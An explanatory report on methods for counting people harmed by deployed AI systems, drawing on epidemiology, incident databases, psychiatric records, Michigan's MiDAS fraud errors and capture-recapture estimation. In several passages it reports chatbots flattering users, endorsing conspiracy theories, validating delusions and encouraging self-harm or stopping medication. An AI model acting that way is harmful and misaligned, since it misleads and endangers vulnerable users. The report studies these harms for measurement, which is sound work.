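# Measuring the Harms of Deployed AI Systems on Dispersed Populations

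## What has to be counted, and among whom

Measuring the harms of deployed AI systems means estimating how many people are harmed by systems already in use, and who those people are. The systems include chatbots, software that ranks job applicants, face recognition in police work and self-driving cars. Developers now commonly test their systems before release, but these tests cannot measure how many people a system later injures, defrauds or shuts out of a job. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on that work and found that validated methods, and even a common vocabulary, were still at an early stage. One difficulty it describes is that a harm may affect thousands of people yet be impossible to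 observe in any one of them.

Epidemiologists and survey statisticians have worked on similar problems for decades, such as counting illnesses that never reach a clinic and people who avoid interviewers. Most of the vocabulary used here comes from those two fields.

### Counts and rates

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has a condition at a point in time or during a stated period. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a stated period. A wrongful arrest happens on a particular day, so incidence suits it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can last for months, so prevalence is usually more useful. However, prevalence can rise while the number of new cases each year stays the same if people take longer to recover.

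Either measure needs a denominator, which is the number of people, uses or decisions among which the counted harms could have occurred. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Measures of Disease Frequency* gives the example of 1,000 flu cases in Ashland, New Hampshire, and 100,000 in New York City. The two counts are not directly comparable because the populations differ so much in size.

With AI, the denominator also changes, often quickly. Imagine a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines, and assume for now that everyone it harms reports the harm.

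| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harms | 200 | 400 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Users | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Harms per 1,000 users | 2 | 2.5 |

Reported harms double while harm per conversation halves. Harm per user rises because the average user now has 25 conversations a year instead of 10. Both rates are correct, but an engineer who wants to know whether the answers have improved needs the rate per conversation, while a health department that wants to know how many residents will fall ill needs the rate per user.

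Not everyone who is harmed reports it, so reports can rise even when harm does not. If 200 people were harmed each year, but the share who complained rose from one in ten to one in five, reports would double from 20 to 40. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public incident databases, which collect mostly news reports of AI failures. A raw count depends on how often each use causes harm, how much the systems are used, and how readily people notice and report harm.

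Operators of self-driving cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork because the industry's published total ran only to May. They scaled up from the figures of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of its share of earlier mileage (49 per cent) and its share of crash reports (68 per cent). Using only one of these shares would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate, so the fall looks real even if its size is uncertain.

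Their calculation for chatbots is less reliable. It covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate of such failures fell. Both counts use the same estimate of user numbers, which largely cancels out when the rate is calculated. The fall therefore comes almost wholly from OpenAI's published scores for its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues also applied to every other company's chatbot. Their own uncertainty calculation gives a weight of only 59 per cent to the conclusion that harm per use is falling while use grows.

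### Choosing a denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of a usable denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception because regulators can see both the crashes and the miles driven. They are only a partial exception, since the 2025 mileage had to be pieced together.

For deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices, often of real people), nobody has settled what to count. The unit could be the number of files generated, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do damage. No registry records any of these, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. This total tracks programmers'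 interest in the tools and probably can't stand in for the number of people a deepfake reached.

Calculating a rate for hiring requires the number of individual decisions that AI shaped, but employers do not have to disclose those decisions, vendors do not report them and no regulator counts them. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but this covers companies rather than decisions. One partial figure came out in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the company stated in filings that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its tools. The figure is for applications, and one person may send hundreds. It excludes successful applications and, as worded, includes any rejection made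 with the software, whether or not an AI feature had ranked the applicant.

Clinical AI has the opposite trouble, with several plausible denominators that give very different answers. Suppose a hospital links ten bad outcomes in a year to patients whose care involved AI:

- Its systems made 1,000,000 inferences, meaning single outputs such as a risk score. The rate is 1 in 100,000.
- Clinicians made 20,000 decisions in response to an AI recommendation. The rate is 1 in 2,000.
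- AI was active in some way during 5,000 patient encounters. The rate is 1 in 500.

The numbers are invented, but the three units are Santoro's. Counting inferences captures everything the software does, including the hundreds of outputs in a single stay that no clinician may look at. Current records rarely allow anyone to trace an outcome to a particular output. Counting decisions ties the rate to the moments when AI affects care. Most health records do not mark those moments today, though better logging could. Encounters are the easiest unit to approximate but also the crudest, since a trivial use of AI counts as much as a decisive one. Santoro adds that each choice implies a view of who is responsible. Presumably a rate per inference directs scrutiny at the model, while a rate per encounter directs it at the hospital that deployed the model.

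Santoro also wants any clinical rate broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. This matters for dispersed harms because a rate of 1 in 2,000 overall can be 1 in 200 among some small group of patients.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes such choices explicit: among a stated group with a stated exposure, how many events of a stated kind occur per period? For face recognition, they ask how many of the people US state or local police arrest each calendar year on a lead from the software are victims of a mistaken match. They concluded that the data for this case would not support even a trend.

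### People who never used the system

A denominator that counts only users leaves out everyone whom a system affects without their using it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by borrowing a distinction from air pollution research, where ambient pollution is the concentration in the shared air and personal exposure is what one individual breathes in. The paper defines personal exposure to AI as direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from systems that institutions and platforms run on people, regardless of what those people choose. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an algorithm decide their insurance claim, order their social media feed or set their waiting time in an emergency department.

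People who don't use AI can still be exposed to it, and there are many of them. In a nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. A chatbot company's records therefore leave out roughly four adults in ten. The omission is uneven, since 73 per cent of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41 per cent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Parikh and colleagues compare using such records to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers only.

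The two kinds of exposure require different evidence. A researcher can ask people about their own chatbot use, or log it, and follow them over time. People often cannot describe their ambient exposure, so the researcher has to compare places or periods in which an institution did and did not use a system, or treat a sudden policy change as a natural experiment.

Parikh and colleagues concede that the distinction is not clear-cut. A person who scrolls through health videos chooses to scroll but does not choose the order in which the videos appear. One person's use can also change what a platform shows to others. The victim of a cloned voice on the telephone is also hard to classify, since the exposure comes from a stranger's deliberate use of AI rather than from the victim's own use or an institution's routine. Such a victim belongs in the denominator, but a list of the voice-cloning tool's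 customers would not include them.

### Why the affected are hard to find

Once the population is defined, researchers still have to find the people in it who were harmed. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) gave the standard definition of a hidden population as one that has no sampling frame (a list or procedure from which to draw a sample) and in which publicly acknowledging membership is potentially threatening. Kalton (2014) adds that most groups that are difficult to sample are also rare. For AI harms, the definition has to be extended to include people who have nothing to hide but do not know they were harmed.

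Nobody has a list of the people who appear in deepfakes, so researchers have no sampling frame and can't pick a random hundred of them to interview. The people who make deepfakes don't register them anywhere, and the people depicted may never see them.

**Rarity.** Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union compilation of ten documented wrongful arrests that followed face-recognition errors in eight US states through 2024. They think this is probably a severe undercount. But even if the true number were a hundred times greater, a random sample of 10,000 US adults would most probably include none of the people arrested.

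**Concealment.** People who lose money to a deepfake investment scam may be ashamed of it. NORC, a US survey organisation, notes that members of hard-to-reach groups may take part in a survey but misreport their status, as when people who have gone bankrupt don't mention it. Official complaints also miss most fraud. Research that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which would mean about twenty victims for every complaint. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much fraud goes unrecorded, because the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before the current scams. It also doesn't measure shame, since a person who never bothered to complain might still tell an interviewer.

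A questionnaire cannot establish whether AI was involved in a decision if the people answering it do not know. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the Workday lawsuit, which is limited to people whose applications were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by the company's AI features. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer switches on and configures the features for itself, so a rejected applicant has no way to check whether they were used.

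These obstacles tend to occur together, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A promise of anonymity helps people report harms they are ashamed of, but not harms they don't know about. A larger sample helps when harms are rare, provided researchers have a list or other source to draw it from.

### Signs, harms and causes

Even a perfect sample leaves three easily confused questions: how many people show a sign of harm, how many were harmed, and how many were harmed because of the system.

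Someone who mentions suicide to a chatbot may be in danger, or may be a novelist or a worried friend. Chatbots responded badly in an estimated 4 million conversations in 2025, but nobody knows how many of the users came to harm. Finding out would require information about what happened to them afterwards, such as a diagnosis or an injury.

Establishing cause is harder still. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. It would enrol teenagers with no earlier diagnosis, record their use over 12 months and count new depressive episodes. Suppose 80 of 1,000 heavy users became depressed, compared with 50 of 1,000 light users. The difference of 30 cases would overstate the chatbots' effect if teenagers already prone to depression were more likely to turn to them for support. If 70 of the heavy users would have become depressed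 anyway, the chatbots account for only 10 cases. The study would therefore have to adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. It would also have to allow for changes the maker makes to the chatbot between measurements.

Santoro makes the same distinction for hospitals. Even an accurately measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show that AI caused them without a controlled comparison with unassisted care. The comparison can also reveal a net benefit despite the harms counted. A thousand crashes by self-driving cars would be a net reduction if human drivers would have had three thousand over the same miles, but a net increase if they would have had five hundred.

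Sometimes a harm can be seen only by comparing groups. For example, a hiring tool might pass 500 of 1,000 younger applicants and 400 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. If nothing else differs between the groups, about 100 older applicants lost an interview because of the tool, but nobody can tell which 100 of the 600 it rejected.

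## Reports, incident databases and clinical records

Most of what we know about people harmed by AI comes from cases that someone happened to report or record, rather than from a sample. A user posts a screenshot, a mother fills in a support group's form, a reporter hears about an arrest, or a psychiatrist mentions ChatGPT in a patient's notes. A case surfaces only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and tells a person or organisation that keeps records.

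A few clear cases can be enough to raise an alarm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, without needing to know how many users had come to harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company had not spotted the problem before release and learned of it from these complaints.

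Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people harmed, which reports cannot provide when the share of harmed people who report is unknown. People who report harm also differ from those who don't, so reports give a distorted picture of who is harmed as well as how many. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people observed differ from the population in the thing being measured.

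### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and accounts with too little detail, they had 95 from people writing about themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians read each account and judged that 102 of the 185 clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

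The clinicians often disagreed about whether an account described delusions. They chose the same answer 71 per cent of the time before a third reader settled the differences. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here kappa was 0.52, a moderate level of agreement. Morrin and colleagues note that brief accounts did not always show how firmly the person held a belief. Another pair of clinicians might well have reached a total quite different from 102.

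The accounts also differ sharply according to who wrote them:

| Share of accounts that mention | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 19% | 48% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot encouraging harm | 21% | 1% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |

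Some of these gaps probably come from the questions. The second-hand form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from other people or described the AI as conscious or alive. It did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 9 per cent means little. Other gaps reflect what each writer could see, because a user knows what the chatbot wrote, while a partner mostly sees the behaviour that followed.

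The gap in loss of insight shows most clearly who reports. Someone convinced that a chatbot has woken up and chosen them as its messenger has no reason to report a harm. People who write about themselves have probably kept some doubts or regained them, and all eight recoveries appear in first-hand accounts. Those who are still deluded mostly enter the collection when someone close to them is alarmed enough to write, so a deluded person who lives alone will probably not appear in either column.

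The share of people admitted to hospital was almost the same in first-hand and second-hand reports, even though the second-hand form had a tick box for hospitalisation. This gives little support to Morrin and colleagues' suggestion that second-hand reports may also describe more severe cases.

Only 86 accounts give a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. That timing is consistent with harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o, or from a memory feature that OpenAI introduced in the same month. But it could also reflect growing chatbot use, and a form that opened in August 2025 would tend to attract people whose troubles were recent. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and warn against using them to infer prevalence or cause.

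### News stories in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection, built mainly from news stories, that held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues tested how well it tracks events involving self-driving cars, a field with a much fuller record. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its roads to report each collision within ten days, and penalises those that don't.

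Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They did this separately for the database's incidents and the state's collision reports, based on the level and recent trend of each series. The two sets of labels matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, which is only slightly better than chance agreement.

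The comparison was partly bound to fail. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, and those months all received the label "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so the state's series never received that label and the 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months the labels agreed 13 times, against roughly 8 expected by chance, which is better but still poor. (The dates in the paper, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months rather than 85, so the exact figures need some caution.)

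A simpler test compares the monthly counts in the database and the state's records, without using the labels. Their correlation was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow news coverage, never produced a statistically significant correlation. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Journalists seem to have covered a small and erratic selection of the collisions.

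Abraham and colleagues argue that a well-informed reader can get more from the same stories than a formula would yield. From the database alone, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. Two of these coincide with important shifts in the state's figures. However, they presumably already knew the industry's history, and by their own account they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

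Demand for numbers can lead journalists to report a warning as a research finding within days. In early 2026 the database's staff published a blog post that called deepfake fraud a default business model. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

What counts as one incident also varies. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. In February 2026 it logged press coverage of a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients as a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), just as it would log a single wrongful arrest.

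### Mentions of chatbots in psychiatric notes

The Danish study drew on clinical records, which avoid some of the problems of volunteered reports. The patient doesn't have to fill in a form, a professional writes the account, and the hospital knows how many patients it treated. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus searched more than ten million notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty misspellings that they had asked ChatGPT to suggest (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

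The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. In six, the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. In five, the patient had used it to count calories in a way that reinforced an eating disorder. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

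Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. They began with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care and kept those whose notes contained AI-related keywords and who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. After they had read the notes and discarded incidental matches, 73 patients remained:

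- In 28, chatbot use had made psychosis worse. Bergson and colleagues call this AI psychosis.
- In another 28, AI featured in a delusion but the notes did not mention any chatbot use. A patient might believe, for instance, that an AI was controlling them.
- The remaining 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

The 28 cases of AI psychosis are 0.013 per cent of all the mental health patients. Bergson and colleagues describe this figure as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but the denominator includes patients without one. The share among patients with a psychosis diagnosis would be higher. They also say the figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate is about five times as large. There is no reason to expect the two to match, because OpenAI's covers chatbot users in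 a single week and Vanderbilt's covers patients over more than three years.

The two hospital searches found more similar rates, with worsened delusions in about 2 in every 10,000 Danish patients and AI psychosis in about 1.3 in every 10,000 at Vanderbilt. Both rates could still be far too low, because they include only cases in which a clinician mentioned the chatbot in the patient's records. To estimate the unrecorded cases, researchers would need at least one more list, compiled in a different way.

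Two filters can keep a harmed patient out of the count. One is the choice of keywords, which limits the search's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags. A note that refers only to Gemini or "an AI app" contains neither of the Danish search terms. At Vanderbilt, the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Researchers can test this filter by reading a random sample of the notes that the search left out.

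Danish clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so their notes include only cases where the subject happened to come up, and researchers can't fill that gap afterwards. As more clinicians hear about the problem, more of them will ask. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in harmful cases over the study period, and calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg".

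The same filter makes two findings from Vanderbilt harder to interpret. Of the 28 cases, 24 (86 per cent) date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that covers a little under 60 per cent of the study. But by then more patients were using chatbots and more clinicians had read about them. The second finding is that 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable, but clinicians may also ask more questions about recent habits when they first meet a patient.

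John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, read about AI psychosis in the news and expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but none came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). The condition may be rare, or many of the people affected may never reach a psychiatrist. Only 55 of the 185 Human Line accounts mention a visit to a health professional, although some writers may have left one out.

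### How drug-safety monitors use volunteered reports

Regulators of medicines have relied on volunteered reports for decades, knowing that doctors and patients leave most suspected side effects unreported. They don't try to turn the reports into a rate. Instead they ask whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a particular drug. This is disproportionality analysis. An invented example shows how it works:

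| | Liver injury | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

If liver injuries make up 4 per cent of the reports about drug X and 1 per cent of the reports about other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 4 divided by 1, or 4. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 2 or more is worth investigating if it is based on at least three reports.

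The method works because some kinds of under-reporting cancel out. If doctors report one in 20 problems with drug X but only one in 50 with other drugs, each row shrinks by its own factor, but the shares within it stay the same. Doctors may also report liver injuries more readily than rashes, whatever the drug. That inflates the liver column in both rows, but a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, removes the effect exactly. In this example, it is (40 × 99,000) ÷ (960 × 1,000), or about 4.1.

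Publicity about one drug and one problem distorts the ratio. If newspapers link drug X with liver damage and reports of that pair triple, the ratio rises from 4 to about 11 with no change in the drug. If drug X instead receives 3,000 extra reports of nausea, liver injuries fall to 1 per cent of its reports. The ratio then drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although just as many patients have liver injuries. Even an undistorted ratio of 4 does not mean that patients on drug X have four times the risk, because the table contains no count of patients.

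A high ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate. Investigators remove duplicate reports, obtain medical records, check the diagnosis and look for other causes. If the signal remains, they turn to data on everyone who took the drug. Dai and colleagues give an example from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and the side effect seemed to be common among vaccinated people generally. Later analysis of the system's reports suggested that the added risk was limited to younger men.

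Little of this would work yet for chatbots. The comparison needs reports about many products on one common form, and each report would have to identify the version, since OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 without changing its name. Press stories about ChatGPT and delusions would also inflate the number of reports linking the two, which is the link being studied. Follow-up would require a way to contact the person. The Human Line Project removed names and contact details before it passed its reports on. This protected people who had described distressing experiences, but it left Morrin and colleagues unable to verify a diagnosis.

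### Proposals for AI reporting systems

Dai and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting. People who have dealt with a particular AI system report what went wrong, an administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger an action chosen beforehand. Existing schemes tend to lack this collective analysis. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found troubling trends in them.

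In one of their examples, a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A non-profit group collects complaints from applicants and tests, as they come in, whether any demographic group is suffering more than its share of harm. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of applicants but files 40 per cent of complaints. Its members then file about 2.7 times as many complaints per person as other applicants. If the analyst assumes that no group is more than twice as ready to complain as another, the group must also be suffering more harm. If readiness to complain could differ threefold, the gap could exist without any difference in harm. The analyst also needs to know the demographic make-up of the applicants.

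A developer that runs its own reporting system knows when it changed its model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore or bury what it finds. An outside group has to rely on publicity or the courts to get changes made, and often depends on grants that run out. Dai and colleagues also expect organised campaigns of false reports, and expect some people not to report because they never hear that they can. As far as they know, no public reporting system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

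In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that a government setting up an adverse-event reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file it and by when, who may see it, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reports. They warn that a broader duty could overwhelm the agency with poor reports or lead companies to comply only superficially.

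The mandatory part is more promising for measurement, because if companies must report every event of a defined kind, the main remaining uncertainty is whether they noticed and reported each one. Calculating a rate would still require a denominator. Neither proposal would help much with cases like a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them.

### Reddit posts as an early warning

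People also describe harms in public without filing a report. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept about 575,000 that seemed to concern harm from AI. The model then sorted the complaints into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones, without starting from an expert's list.

This turned up harms that expert lists had missed. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion, a harm with no equivalent category in any of the expert lists Rowe and colleagues reviewed. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The rise was visible within days.

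The number of posts does not reliably indicate how many people were harmed. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The count includes fears about AI as well as injuries from it, and 45 per cent of the posts were categorised as user frustration, much of it routine complaints about the product.

The filter also made mistakes. Two researchers checked 50 of the posts it kept and found that 15 did not describe an AI harm. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 kept posts do not describe one. Rowe and colleagues report that the filter caught 97 per cent of genuine harm posts, but they measured this on a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts. In the full collection, the filter rejected up to nine posts for every one it kept. The two researchers also checked 50 rejected posts, and one described a genuine harm. If that rate held throughout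 the collection, the filter would have missed around 100,000 harm posts and caught closer to 80 per cent. This estimate relies on a single post, but the published figure is probably too high.

Monthly harm posts rose over the 18 months, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to wider use of AI and growing harm. Part of the rise may come from how they chose the forums. They picked the 1,000 with the highest share of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, so a forum that had discussed AI harms heavily in early 2025 and then moved on would be less likely to be included.

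### Michigan's unemployment-fraud files

Sometimes an institution's own records list everyone a system assessed, so researchers don't need volunteers or a sample. In 2013 Michigan began using an automated system called MiDAS to process unemployment benefits, and findings of fraud rose sharply. The accused had 30 days to object. After that, the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from their wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state's Auditor General, only 8 per cent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal and many of the accused had never received a notice.

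Appeals are a kind of volunteered report, and few people made them. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw unemployment insurance, eventually went back through the state's fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. It counted 4,955 that had gone through an appeal and reviewed the 62,784 that had not. About 44,000 of the unappealed findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong, and the state refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). There were about nine wrongful unappealed findings for every case that went through an appeal.

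The review also shows that a partial count can be very misleading, even when it is based on official files. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that in late 2016 the state had checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93 per cent. The following May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases reviewed so far that year. Applied to all 62,784 unappealed cases, the earlier rate would have given about 58,000 wrongful findings and the later one about 30,000.

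The rates differed because they covered different kinds of cases. The computer had resolved 40,195 of the unappealed cases by itself, and reviewers reversed 85 per cent of those. It had started the other 22,589 and then referred them for investigation. Judging by the totals, reviewers reversed about 44 per cent of that group.

Even the full review has limits, because the state was checking its own work and counted cases rather than people. One person could have several cases, and all the cases together, including those that went to appeal, involved 49,910 people. The refunds also do not show what happened to families while the state was taking their wages. Still, Michigan could reopen each file and apply the legal test for fraud again. An employer could list every applicant its software rejected, but its files would not show which of them deserved an interview.

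## Estimating unrecorded cases from overlapping lists

Michigan could go back through every file, but researchers studying most AI harms have at best a few partial lists, such as a hospital's cases and a support group's members. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between such lists to estimate how many people are on none of them. Biologists were early users of the method, for counting fish. They caught some, marked and released them, and later checked how many fish in a second catch carried a mark. If few did, the water held far more fish than they had caught.

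For people, two organisations' lists replace the two catches. Suppose a support group knows of 200 people in one country whom a chatbot harmed last year, a legal clinic knows of 150, and 10 people are on both lists. Those 10 are one-fifteenth of the clinic's list. If the support group reached the clinic's clients at the same rate as everyone else who was harmed, the 200 people it knows of are also one-fifteenth of the total, so the estimated total is 3,000. The lists contain only 340 different people, which would leave 2,660 on neither. If 20 people were on both lists, the estimated total would halve to 1,500.

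This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both, the total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

It tends to come out too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For the lists with 10 shared names, the estimate is about 2,758. The 95 per cent interval, a range calculated so that it should contain the true figure 95 times in 100, runs from about 1,300 to 4,200. It is this wide because the lists share so few names.

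### What pushes the estimate up or down

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies the method to two patient databases and sets out four conditions for using it. The population must be closed, the matching must be reliable, every case must have the same chance of being on a given list, and the lists must be independent.

A population is closed if nobody enters or leaves it between the lists. If the support group's list covers 2025 and the clinic's covers 2026, someone who recovered in between is unlikely to be on both, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns that even during a two-day count, children who moved in or out would have inflated its totals.

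Missed matches also push the estimate up. If 20 people are on both lists but half of them gave one organisation a nickname, the researcher finds 10 matches and reports 3,000 people instead of 1,500. Mistaking two people called Maria Garcia for one lowers the estimate.

Unequal chances of being listed usually make the estimate too low, because the same outspoken people appear on multiple lists. In a hypothetical population of 3,000 harmed people, 500 are outspoken and have a 20 per cent chance of joining the support group and a 15 per cent chance of going to the clinic. The other 2,500 have chances of 4 and 3 per cent. The lists will again have about 200 and 150 names, but about 18 will be on both, and the estimate will be 1,667. If the support group instead attracts mainly young people and the clinic mainly old ones, the estimate will be too high because the overlap will be too small.

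Lists are independent if being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If a support group sends its members to the clinic, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. If members get what they need from the group and never go to the clinic, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* found that extra overlap commonly arises because the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who must notify the disease registers. A psychiatrist who notes that a chatbot worsened a patient's delusions might also report the case to a regulator, creating the same kind of overlap.

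### Adding a third list

A third list makes it possible to measure some of this dependence. Suppose referrals from the support group to the clinic have raised the overlap to 20, and that 300 harmed people have also complained to a regulator:

| | Complained to regulator | Did not complain |
|---|---|---|
| Support group and clinic | 2 | 18 |
| Support group only | 18 | 162 |
| Clinic only | 13 | 117 |
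| Neither | 267 | unknown |

The support group and clinic lists alone would give an estimate of 1,500 people. Among people who complained, however, we know how many were on both lists, on each list alone, and on neither, so we can measure the effect of the referrals. The odds of being on the clinic's list are about 2.3 times as high for support group members as for others, since (2 × 267) ÷ (18 × 13) is about 2.3. If the same ratio holds among people who did not complain, the number of people on none of the three lists must be 2,403. Adding the 597 people on at least one list gives 3,000.

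Log-linear models extend this reasoning to any number of lists. They calculate the expected number in each cell by multiplying a base figure by a factor for each list and, where two lists are related, a factor for that pair. Three lists give seven known counts, just enough to estimate one base figure, three list factors and three pair factors. No count is left to estimate a factor for all three lists together, so the analyst has to assume there isn't one. In the example, this means assuming that the ratio of 2.3 also holds among people who did not complain. That assumption would be false if the support group referred only members who had not yet gone to the regulator.

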